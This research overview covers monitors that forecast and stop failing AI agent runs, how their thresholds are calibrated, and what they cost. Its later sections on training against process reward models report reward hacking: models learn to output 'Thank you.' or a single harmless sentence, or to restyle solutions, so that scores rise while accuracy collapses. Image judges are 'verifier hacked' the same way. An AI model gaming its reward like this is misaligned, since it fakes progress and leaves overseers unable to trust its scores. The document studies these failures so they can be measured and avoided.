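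Final answers alone did nearly as well as step labels on ProcessBench, which seems to conflict with the Qwen team's results. One likely reason is that a language model had already filtered out many final-answer examples in which the answer and the reasoning disagreed. The PRM also used only a fifth of the human step labels. As with Conditional Reward Modeling, the combined score does not explicitly predict future mistakes.

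## Stopping agent runs that are expected to fail

A search that keeps several partial solutions can drop a good one and still reach the answer through another. An agent usually has only one run under way, so a monitor that ends it by mistake loses the result. Designers of stopping rules therefore often start by limiting false stops, for example to 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, and then save as much computation as that limit allows.

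The limit on wrongly stopping good runs applies to the whole run, but the monitor can make that mistake at every check. Suppose it checks six times, and each check alone would let 98% of good runs continue. If all six checks would stop the same good runs, 98% survive. If their mistakes are independent, about 89% survive (0.98⁶), and if no two checks would stop the same good run, 88% survive. Dividing the limit equally between the checks keeps the total within the limit, but each check then stops very few runs.

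### A cascade of probes

Ruan and colleagues set one limit for the whole run and use a search to divide it among the checks. After each of the first six rounds, a probe computes a failure score from the agent's internal activations, taken from one layer at the last token of the agent's action. If the score exceeds that round's threshold, the monitor stops the run. Each round has its own probe, trained on the final outcomes of runs that were still going at that point.

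The thresholds come from a four-step procedure:

1. For each round, choose the share of good runs that must survive the check: 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% or 100%.
2. Find the lowest threshold that achieves this share on a set of calibration runs, with an allowance for luck.
3. Repeat this for all 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations of shares, and simulate each combination on a second set of tasks.
4. Keep the combinations whose survival rate over the whole run beats the target by at least two percentage points, and use the one that saves the most computation. If none qualifies, stop nothing.

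The allowance for luck is the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, the lowest true survival rate consistent with the calibration runs at 95% confidence. Suppose a check must let 95% of good runs through, and there are 100 good calibration runs. If 99 survive, the bound is 95.3%, which meets the target. If 98 survive, it falls to 93.8%. The check may therefore stop at most one of the 100, although a 95% target seems to allow five.

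The search is useful because stopping a run earlier saves more computation, but the probe may predict poorly that early. Over a third of the runs have finished by the end of the second round, so later checks can save less. Some probes became accurate much sooner than others. In TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, the AUC for Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.86 after the first round. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the AUC for Qwen3-1.7B was 0.59 after the first round, 0.90 after the third and above 0.92 later. The failures of Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop were almost unpredictable for the first two rounds. Some of the early accuracy may come from recognising hard tasks, since these AUCs compare runs on different tasks.

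The table shows the share of generated tokens that the cascade saved, next to the best policy with a single check:

| Environment and model | Cascade, 90% target | Single check, 90% target | Cascade, 95% target | Single check, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% | 10.7% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% | 14.3% |
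| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% | 8.0% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% | 3.8% |

Giving every round the same share saved at most 8.3% at the 90% target and nothing at the 95% target. When Ruan and colleagues replaced the activations with simple behavioural features, such as token probabilities and error messages, the saving for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop at the 95% target also fell, from 41.6% to 9.9%.

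These figures are averages over 20 random splits of the tasks. The average survival rate stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target, but individual splits varied more. In a separate test with Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the survival rate fell below a 95% target in 10 of 20 splits when the search had no safety margin, and in 1 of 20 with the two-point margin.

The models are small and the environments are simple, with runs of at most 20 rounds in TextCraft and 10 in WebShop. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the cascade saved 10.7% of tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B at the 95% target and 2.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. The smaller model rarely succeeded there, so the calibration set contained few successful runs and the cascade stopped very few runs.

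### How many successes a guarantee needs

A search over 46,656 combinations may find one that does well on the validation tasks partly by chance. For a firm guarantee, Ruan and colleagues freeze the chosen cascade and test it once on new runs. If the true survival rate is ρ, the chance that n new good runs all survive is ρⁿ. To rule out a rate of ρ or lower at 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

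ρⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln ρ

Certifying a survival rate of ρ = 0.99 takes at least 299 good runs, and ρ = 0.98 takes at least 149. With 114 good runs, an operator can certify a rate of at most about 97.4%. A better probe would not change these limits, because even a monitor that never stops a run needs 299 good runs to certify that it keeps 99% of them.

An operator would want more than the minimum of 299 successful runs, since a single false stop among 299 makes the test fail. A cascade that keeps 99.5% of successful runs on average would pass only 22% of the time. Failed runs don't count towards the total. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 attempts, and at that rate 299 successes would take about 1,350 attempts.

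The guarantee covers only new runs that resemble the test runs. If the agent or the mix of tasks changes, the operator has to collect new labelled runs and start again.

### StopLoss: forecasts from visible text

Companies that sell access to closed models don't usually expose the models' activations. Liang and colleagues designed StopLoss for this situation, so it uses only the visible record of a coding agent's run. At each check, it uses the step number and the last three actions with their results.

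The monitor is a language model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned to answer with one of three words. During training, every excerpt from a failed run gets the label "abort". Excerpts from successful runs get "continue", except those from the last two steps, which get "deliver". At run time, the monitor's failure score is the probability of "abort" relative to the other two words, averaged over five separately trained copies. The monitor checks a run at step 5 and every three steps after that.

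Liang and colleagues trained the monitor on 4,867 coding tasks, most of them attempted by GPT-5.6 Luna. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and on 266 Python tasks from the more expensive SWE-bench Pro. For Luna's runs, the monitor's AUC at step 5 was 0.642 on Verified and 0.645 on Pro. Without training, the monitor scored 0.494 and 0.450, no better than guessing.

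To set the threshold, Liang and colleagues took 90 successful runs on other tasks and recorded each run's highest score across all checks. They used the highest score because a single crossing at any check ends the run. They then set the threshold to stop at most 5% of these runs, or four of the 90. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they used a separate set of its own successful runs.

They judge the result by cost per retained success, which is the total spent on running and monitoring the agent divided by the number of successes that survive:

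| Benchmark and agent | Good runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per retained success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

The 4.5% saving on Verified depends on only nine stopped runs, six of the 119 failing runs and three of the 306 good ones. With an AUC of 0.64, the scores of good and failing runs overlap heavily, so a threshold high enough to let nearly all the good runs finish also lets most of the failing ones finish.

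Two runs show why the scores overlap. In one, the agent repeatedly tried to recover a stuck terminal and StopLoss gave the run a failure score of 0.955, but the finished patch passed its tests. In the other, the agent's own tests passed, it was ready to submit, and the failure score never rose above 0.550, but the patch failed the benchmark's tests.

### How a 5% limit became 28%

With Luna as the agent, the same monitor and threshold stopped 1.0% of good runs on Verified and 27.8% on Pro. The monitor ranked runs about equally well on both, with an AUC of 0.622 on Verified and 0.614 on Pro when Liang and colleagues compared excerpts at similar levels of spending. But if every score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same while more runs cross a fixed threshold.

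Liang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra false stops. Successful runs on Pro may have received higher scores, and they were longer, which gave the monitor more chances to stop them. The median successful run took 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, so the monitor checked it four times instead of three. If each check carried the same risk, the fourth would raise the false-stop rate only from 1.0% to about 1.3%, and reaching 27.8% would take nearly 100 checks per run. Higher scores for successful runs are therefore probably the main cause.

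The threshold failed because the monitor scored good runs on Pro differently from the good runs used for calibration. The small size of the calibration set can't explain the failure. With 90 good runs, a threshold meant to stop 5% of good runs could easily have a true false-stop rate of up to about 10%, but the observed rate of 27.8% is far higher. On Pro, StopLoss stopped 40 of Luna's good runs and only 30 of its failing ones.

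An operator who starts using a monitor on new tasks should therefore let the first runs finish and record where the monitor would have stopped them. Even 50 good runs would have been enough to reveal a rate like the one on Pro, since about 14 of them would have crossed the threshold.

### Monitors that read less

*AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to save battery power when agents run on a laptop, so it uses only numbers that the computer already has. For each step, these are the ten lowest token probabilities, the number of tokens written and the amount of text repeated from the step before. Low probabilities suggest uncertainty, and repetition suggests that the model is stuck in a loop. At one fixed step, a set of decision trees uses these numbers to forecast how the run will end.

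With models of 30 billion parameters, the forecasts had an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7 in the early steps, in both web research and coding. Using them to stop runs reduced wasted energy by 15% to 20% and lost less than 5% of the successes. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the forecasts were no better than guessing, because its token probabilities were much the same in good and failing runs. Ruan and colleagues found a strong signal in the activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, though on different tasks.

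Pham and colleagues define wasted energy as all energy used by runs that end in failure, including runs that would have succeeded if the monitor had not stopped them. A false stop therefore wastes all the energy the run has already used. On one set of web questions, stopping runs too readily reduced the energy savings for this reason.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* describes a monitor called FailFast, which reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. It has 0.6 billion parameters, and a version with four billion generally caught fewer failures. FailFast is trained on progress during each run as well as the final outcome, so it can learn about progress even from failed runs. To measure progress, the researchers replayed each run's commands, tested the unfinished patch after each edit, and recorded what share of the originally failing tests now passed.

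With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent and a limit of 5% false stops, FailFast caught 30.5% of failing runs and saved 20.4% of all tokens. An adapted version of AgentStop saved 12.5%. Failing runs tend to be longer, so a rule that looked only at the number of steps saved 11.4%, more than half of FailFast's saving. Without retraining, FailFast saved 14.6% to 16.0% for three other agents, including the closed model Gemini 3 Flash.

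FailFast had an easier test than StopLoss because it set its thresholds using forecasts for the same tasks on which it reported results. A check with separate tasks gave nearly the same figures, but those tasks also came from SWE-bench Verified, so nobody knows whether the 5% limit would have held on another benchmark.

### Learning from final outcomes alone

StopLoss uses only the last three steps, so it may no longer account for an early mistake. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a summary of the whole run. A parser turns each step into a record of the action, the tool, the result and a few other fields. After each record, a small recurrent network updates the summary and estimates the risk of failure. The same action can therefore lead to different risk estimates, depending on the steps before it.

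PrefixGuard also learns only from final outcomes, but its labels depend on how far ahead the operator wants to look. For a warning horizon of H steps, the label is:

label = 1 if the run fails and at most H steps remain, otherwise 0

With H = 3, the early part of a failing run counts as safe, whereas with no limit on H, every step gets a 1, as in StopLoss. The table compares these two choices at a nominal limit of 10% false alarms. "Run left" is the average share of a failing run that remained when the alarm came, counting missed failures as zero.

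| Benchmark | Failures caught, H = 3 | Run left, H = 3 | Failures caught, no limit | Run left, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | nearly 100% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

The unlimited horizon is clearly better for saving computation. On SkillsBench, the short horizon catches slightly more failures, but so late that stopping the runs saves almost no computation. A simpler method in the same study caught every failing run on three of the benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left on average. The number of failures caught is therefore of little use for judging a stopping rule unless we also know when it caught them.

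Huang and colleagues set their threshold much as Liang and colleagues did, using the highest score in each successful calibration run. The actual false-alarm rate ranged from about 7% on WebArena to 13% on τ²-Bench, much closer to its target than StopLoss was on Pro. But the calibration and test runs came from the same mix of tasks and agents, and every test task also appeared in the training data. The monitor may therefore have partly learned which tasks agents tend to fail, and its performance on unseen tasks and agents has not been measured.

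Huang and colleagues also converted the monitor into a small state machine, in which each state has its own failure risk. An operator can replay a run to see at which step it entered a risky state. They combined one of these machines with five rules for retail agents, such as cancelling only pending orders. Of 265 runs counted as successful in the benchmark, 21 broke at least one rule. A monitor trained only on the benchmark's success labels would treat such runs as good.

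Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, address a different weakness of labels copied from the final outcome. They asked three language models to rate how relevant each turn of a failed conversation or agent run was to the failure. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns were rated highly relevant, and the first of these came an average of 59% to 84% of the way through. People who rated 50 of the runs found a similar pattern.

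Copying the final label to every turn therefore labels many turns "failing" when they show no visible sign of trouble. The best prediction is still the correct value, as shown earlier, but a network trained on limited data may struggle to find the few turns that matter. Baidya and colleagues train a second network in much the same way as the weakest-link training described earlier. This network scores a whole run by a weighted average of the risks of its turns, and training compares that score with the final outcome. Unlike in weakest-link training, the network learns the weights separately from the risks.

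The weights depend on the complete run, so another network learns to estimate them from the turns seen so far. The monitor then combines the largest contributions with an ordinary forecast. When an alarm went off as soon as the forecast crossed a threshold, this combination raised the best accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% on customer-support conversations. The improvement was smaller for agents, from 74.8% to 76.8% on AppWorld, which tests the use of apps, and from 92.5% to 94.6% on ALFWorld.

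Baidya and colleagues also train a policy that decides when to raise the alarm. It has a setting α, which the operator can change without retraining:

objective = α × (reward for a correct verdict) − (1 − α) × (cost of delay)

The higher α is, the more evidence the policy waits for before acting. Operators can conveniently adjust α when their priorities change, but it doesn't limit false stops, because the objective treats a false alarm and a missed failure as equally bad. An operator who must keep 95% of good runs would still have to calibrate the policy to meet that target.

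### Starting again after a stop

A false stop does less harm if the agent gets another attempt. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* tests this with a monitor that is allowed to stop up to 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. At that limit, the monitor catches 68.3% of Qwen3.6-27B's failing runs. Out of 100 runs, it stops about 39, of which 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded.

If the agent simply starts again, it solves 20.2% of the tasks it would have failed, a gain of 4.6 successes per 100 runs. It also fails 27.5% of the tasks it would have solved, a loss of 4.4. The two nearly cancel out, so the success rate rises only from 66.6% to 66.8%.

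RestartSmart gives the new run access to the code changes from the stopped run. The agent can inspect, apply or ignore them, but it doesn't see the earlier reasoning, because that might lead it into the same mistakes. This design raises the gain to 6.6 successes and cuts the loss to 1.4, for a success rate of 71.8%. The controller lets the agent finish its current edit before ending the old run, since a half-finished change is less useful.

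The extra successes require 43.8% more tokens than single runs without a monitor. Tokens per success therefore rise by about a third, so the method solves more tasks but doesn't save money. Other systems try to correct a run while it continues, which raises different problems.

### The break-even condition

Liang and colleagues derive a simple test of whether stopping lowers the cost per success. Let g be the share of execution cost that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the original execution cost, and r the share of successes lost to false stops. Spending changes by a factor of 1 − g + m and successes by a factor of 1 − r, so:

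new cost per success / old cost per success = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

This ratio is below 1 only when g > m + r, that is, when the execution saved exceeds the monitoring overhead plus the share of successes lost.

The most accurate monitor in the study failed this test. Claude Opus 5, reading the same excerpts as StopLoss, judged Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on Verified with an AUC of 0.747, compared with 0.561 for StopLoss. It stopped 32.3% of the failing runs and only 4.3% of the good ones, which avoided 16.0% of the execution cost. But its checks cost 44.9% of the original execution cost, so the cost per success rose by 34.7%:

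(1 − 0.160 + 0.449) / (1 − 0.043) ≈ 1.347

On Verified, Opus's decisions would have lowered the cost per success by about 12% if its checks had been free, but each check cost about 7.7 cents, compared with about 0.02 cents for StopLoss. On Pro, where the agent's runs were more expensive and Opus's checks cost about 2.6 cents each, Opus lowered the cost per success by 26.5%. Operators can therefore afford a strong judge for expensive runs, or they can use a small monitor for most checks and call the judge only when the monitor's score is high.

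A lower cost per success is not always a gain. On Pro with Luna, StopLoss cut spending by about 45% and successes by 28%. That is attractive if the operator can spend the savings on other tasks that are just as valuable, but not if the operator needs those particular tasks solved. To allow for this, let w be the value of a success divided by what it costs to produce one without a monitor. Stopping then pays if:

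g − m > r × w

Setting w = 1 gives the original condition. The table shows the largest w at which each policy would still be worthwhile. The first row leaves out the cost of monitoring, which Ruan and colleagues did not measure, and assumes that the cascade exactly meets its target.

| Policy | Net spending saved (g − m) | Successes lost (r) | Largest w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe cascade, TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, 95% target | 45% | 5% | 9 |
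| StopLoss, Verified with Luna | 5.4% | 1.0% | 5.5 |
| StopLoss, Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 8.4% | 4.3 |
| FailFast, Qwen3.6-27B, 5% limit | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| FailFast, Qwen3.6-27B, 25% limit | 49% | 25% | 2 |
| StopLoss, Pro with Luna | 45% | 27.8% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 as judge, Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −29% | 4.3% | none |

A successful patch on Verified cost well under a dollar with Luna, and many companies would value a fixed bug at far more than 5.5 times that. For them, none of these policies would pay off unless the agent retried the stopped tasks or the savings were spent on other runs that succeeded.

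The condition is easier to meet when the agent's results have no value of their own, as in benchmark testing, where a wrong prediction only makes the score less accurate. Singapore Management University describes EarlyEval, which ends a test run once it can predict success or failure with high confidence. It cut 13% to 26% of the steps and predicted the outcome correctly 89% to 97% of the time.

Building a monitor also has a one-off cost. Ruan and colleagues divide it by the net saving per run to find how many runs it takes to break even. If collecting the training data costs as much as 800 ordinary runs and the monitor saves an average of 20% of the cost of a run, it breaks even after 4,000 runs. An operator who already has logs of finished runs would need fewer. If the agent or its tasks change before the 4,000th run, the cost may never be recovered.

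## What changes when the forecast is acted on

A forecast of value assumes that the continuation policy will finish the output without interference. But operators usually want forecasts so that they can interfere, by keeping the candidates with the highest scores, training models to earn higher scores, or interrupting runs that seem likely to fail. A forecaster that did well on recorded runs can do much worse once operators use it this way.

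### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a search scores 100 partial outputs that all have a true value of 0.5, and the scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average to zero, but the highest score will be about 0.75 because it belongs to the output with the largest positive error. With 10 outputs the highest score would be about 0.65, and with 1,000 about 0.82. An operator who treats the score of 0.75 as a forecast will expect a 75% success rate, but the actual rate will be 50%.

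Real candidates also differ in value. If their true values vary around 0.5 with standard deviation τ, the errors have standard deviation σ, and both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a candidate's value is:

0.5 + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (score − 0.5)

When τ and σ are both 0.1, the best of 100 candidates scores about 0.85 and is worth about 0.68. The score is a bad forecast, but picking that candidate is still much better than picking one at random.

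Picking the highest-scoring candidate can favor worse candidates when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose half of the candidates have a value of 0.6 and always score exactly 0.6, while the rest have a value of 0.5 and scores with normally distributed errors (standard deviation 0.1). With one candidate of each kind, the search picks the worse one 16% of the time. With five of each, it picks one of the worse kind 58% of the time, and with fifty of each, almost always. The rate rises because a wider search includes more noisy scores, so it is more likely that at least one exceeds 0.6.

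New rollouts from the selected output give an unbiased estimate of its value, because their errors are independent of the errors in the estimates used to select it.

### Wider searches with imperfect scores

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, which simply writes complete solutions independently. At each step, the search generated eight candidates for every partial solution it kept, and either a value model or a PRM chose among them. The researchers measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right. The table shows how far the search was ahead of or behind repeated sampling on MATH problems with DeepSeekMath 7B, in percentage points:

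| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The search was always ahead with one finished solution but always behind with 32. It fell further behind on hard problems, where a search should be most useful. The comparison favours the search, which generates about eight times as many tokens for each finished solution, so part of its lead with one solution may come from the extra computation.

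Yu and colleagues found that in 77% to 89% of failed searches that used a value model, at least one candidate at some step could still have reached the right answer, but the search dropped every such candidate. They counted a candidate as viable if any of its rollouts (four for GSM8K, 16 for MATH) succeeded. With 16 rollouts, a candidate with a 10% chance of success per rollout qualifies 81% of the time, so the low scores of some dropped candidates were probably accurate. Search also reduces variety. All 32 surviving solutions may share an early step, and a mistake there can spoil them all, which is less likely to happen with 32 independent attempts.

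Viable candidates survived more often when the researchers added randomness to the selection. Instead of keeping the top eight of 64 candidates, they drew eight with probabilities based on exp(score/T). At T = 10, scores between 0 and 1 barely affect the draw, but at least one viable candidate survived 6.1 percentage points more often on MATH, and 11.2 points more often on the hardest problems when the training data excluded them. Variety tends to raise this measure, so the gains don't show that a nearly random search would solve more problems.

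The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers did not test larger verifiers, which might keep their advantage for longer. Coverage is useful only if someone can identify the right solution afterwards, for example with a proof checker.

### Small errors in long outputs

Errors can also build up along a single output. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with random texts made of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where *c* is forbidden. An exact value function would make the sampler write *a* and *b* equally often. If the value model overrates every text that ends in *a* by 10%, the chance of writing *a* rises from 50% to 52.4% at each step. This hardly matters for one letter, but a text of 1,000 letters will contain about 524 *a*'s instead of 500, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. The distance between the intended and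 actual distributions grows roughly with the square root of the length until the two barely overlap.

No text in this example contains a "c", so the error changes the mix of outputs without making any of them fail. If writing "a" also made failure more likely, the success rate would fall too.

Errors do not build up in this way if the value model's forecasts are exact for a slightly different reward, because such forecasts do not drift from step to step. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the final error then depends on the size of the forecast errors, not on the length of the text.

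Their remedy for other errors is a sampler called VGB, which at each step either adds a token or removes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the language model and the value estimates. VGB enters an opening too often if the value estimates overrate it, but it also backs out too often, and the two effects cancel. If the sampler has access to the true reward of finished texts and runs for long enough, its finished texts follow the intended distribution even when the estimates along the way are wrong. In tests that included balanced brackets and Python test cases, VGB reproduced the intended distribution better than simpler samplers. However, the computation used to generate erased tokens is wasted.

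### Images chosen by one judge

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, found a milder version of the problem in images. For each prompt, they gave FLUX.1-dev enough computation to finish about 96 images and let one judge choose the best. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and a separate language model graded the results from 0 to 100:

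| Judge that chose the image | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Separate grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one image) | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank from all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Choosing images by either aesthetic score or CLIPScore slightly lowered the other score. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. The harm stays small because the search can pick only images that the generator would have made anyway. Averaging the ranks from three judges gave the best grade, probably because the judges make different errors.

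An evaluation that uses the same judge as the search can miss this harm. *Flash-BoN* (2026) includes an example in which ImageReward gave its highest score to an image that violated the prompt because it contained a banana.

Steering with gradients can do more damage because it alters the image. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) describes steering FLUX.1-dev towards a "blueness" reward, the average amount of blue minus the amounts of red and green. Plain steering produced blue images that were missing the artist or the candles in the prompt. Damping the reward produced an image that was still very blue but contained both.

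Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, mainly blame fine-tuning for this kind of over-optimisation. They argue that fine-tuned models gain target reward at the expense of variety and of rewards outside the training goal, while ordinary guidance has the opposite fault and does not raise the target reward enough. Their method, DAS, resamples candidates by their previews but gives early previews little weight. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes its intermediate targets, in which a noisy image's usual probability is multiplied by:

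exp(λₜ × reward of the preview)

In DAS, λₜ rises from 0 at full noise to its final value λ. If λₜ is 0.5 early on and 5 at the end, a preview score 0.2 higher multiplies a candidate's weight by about 1.1 early on and 2.7 at the end. A blurred early preview is therefore less likely to eliminate a good candidate. In the DAS paper's tests, the method matched or exceeded fine-tuning on the target reward while preserving variety.

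### Training against step scores

When a forecast is used to select among candidates, its errors matter only if they affect those candidates. Training on the forecast can do more harm, because it makes outputs with overrated steps more common. The DeepSeek researchers gave this as one reason for dropping process reward models (PRMs).

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace part of the problem to how reinforcement learning usually assigns credit. It credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. The table applies this rule to a wrong solution from their training runs, in which the first three steps only plan the work:

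| Step | PRM score | Summed credit | Minimum credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Assigning credit by summing step scores makes planning steps more likely and solution steps less likely, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. Extra steps also raise the total if each one earns a positive score.

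The remedy is to judge a solution by its worst step. Each step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps get no credit. The mistake and the steps leading to it then become less likely, and adding easy steps can't raise the credit. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a softer version that multiplies each score by a weight proportional to exp(−score/T), so low scores count most.

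Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed credit collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Training with minimum credit raised the average to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on checked final answers. Training with PRM scores also reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% as many steps.

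But taking the minimum only delayed the problem. At training step 270, the PRM's rewards rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all. The PRM gave these harmless replies high scores because it scores each step of a reply without taking into account whether anything follows. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version, which an operator could not have identified without knowing the right answers.

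Providing known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. But in another run that used some known answers and doubled the PRM's rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems with scores from a process reward model (PRM) as the only reward. With a Skywork PRM that estimates the chance of success, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

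Training raised the model's average reward on AIME 2025 problems from 0.246 to 0.641. When the researchers reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics, the reward fell to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for (0.641 − 0.472)/(0.641 − 0.246), or 43%, of the gain. Before any training, rewording had changed the scores of a larger Skywork PRM by less than 0.1 in most cases. A test on ordinary solutions can therefore miss a weakness that training later exploits.

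In another experiment, a model was trained with the Qwen team's seven-billion-parameter process reward model, which is good at finding mistakes. The reward was the minimum of its step scores. Within 100 training steps, the model earned a perfect reward by always writing only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so its minimum score is high. Even a good error detector combined with the minimum rule can therefore reward a model that doesn't attempt the problem.

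AIME problems were far too hard for this small model, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. The experiment shows that rewards can rise without accuracy improving, but it is not a fair test of whether PRMs can help on problems within a model's reach. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that PRMs can help on such problems, at least until the model begins to exploit them.

### When a warning ruins a good run

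An operator can also use a forecast to correct a run in progress. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a critic, a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that predicts whether an agent will fail. The critic's AUC was 0.94 on tasks outside its training data. When it put the probability of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again or added a warning to the agent's instructions. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

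The table shows success rates on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and on the household tasks of ALFWorld. The figures with the critic come from the best of four versions in each case:

| Agent | HotPotQA alone | HotPotQA with critic | ALFWorld alone | ALFWorld with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
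| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The critic lowered MiniMax's success rate on HotPotQA by 26 percentage points. On ALFWorld, where agents usually fail, it helped slightly, but only Qwen's gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant (p = 0.014).

Three rates explain why the same critic can help or harm. Let p be the failure rate without the critic, r the share of failing tasks that the critic rescues, and d the share of successful tasks that it ruins. Then:

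change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The critic helps only if p exceeds a threshold:

p* = d / (r + d)

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, r was about 0.12 and d about 0.56. The threshold was therefore 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. With the same r and d but a failure rate of 50%, the critic would lower the success rate by 22 points.

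The pilot is too small to estimate the threshold precisely. Its figures are consistent with three runs of each task, which would give 16 successes, nine of which the critic turned into failures. With so few successes, the true d could plausibly be between 0.33 and 0.77. If r stays at 0.12, the threshold ranges from 73% to 87%, and a lower r could raise it above the observed failure rate. The later test on 202 tasks found a gain, though a smaller one.

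On HotPotQA and on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, every ruined run had an intervention at the start, when the agent was about to answer correctly. One agent immediately identified the star of "Roseanne" who appears in "Scream 2". The critic triggered a search and then objected to it, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of runs with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

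Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's response to correction matters more than the critic's accuracy. A comparison using Qwen on HotPotQA supports this. The success rate was 57% when the agent was left alone, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random. The rate was 53% when interventions were allowed only after step 5.

However, false alarms were common despite the high AUC. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs, the critic intervened at least three times in 78, but only 42 of the tasks had failed without it. It must therefore have interrupted at least 36 runs on tasks that the agent could solve alone. A critic that is more accurate in use should do less harm, but the possible gain is small. Even if the critic had intervened only in runs that would have failed, it would have raised the three agents' success rates on HotPotQA by 4 to 8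 points.

### Choosing between finished runs

When d is larger than r, Vasudev and colleagues recommend running the agent twice without interruption and choosing the better result. Choosing afterward can't ruin either run. On HotPotQA, perfect choices would raise the success rate by 11 points for Qwen, 7 for GLM and 11 for MiniMax, while perfectly targeted interventions would raise it by 8, 5 and 4 points.

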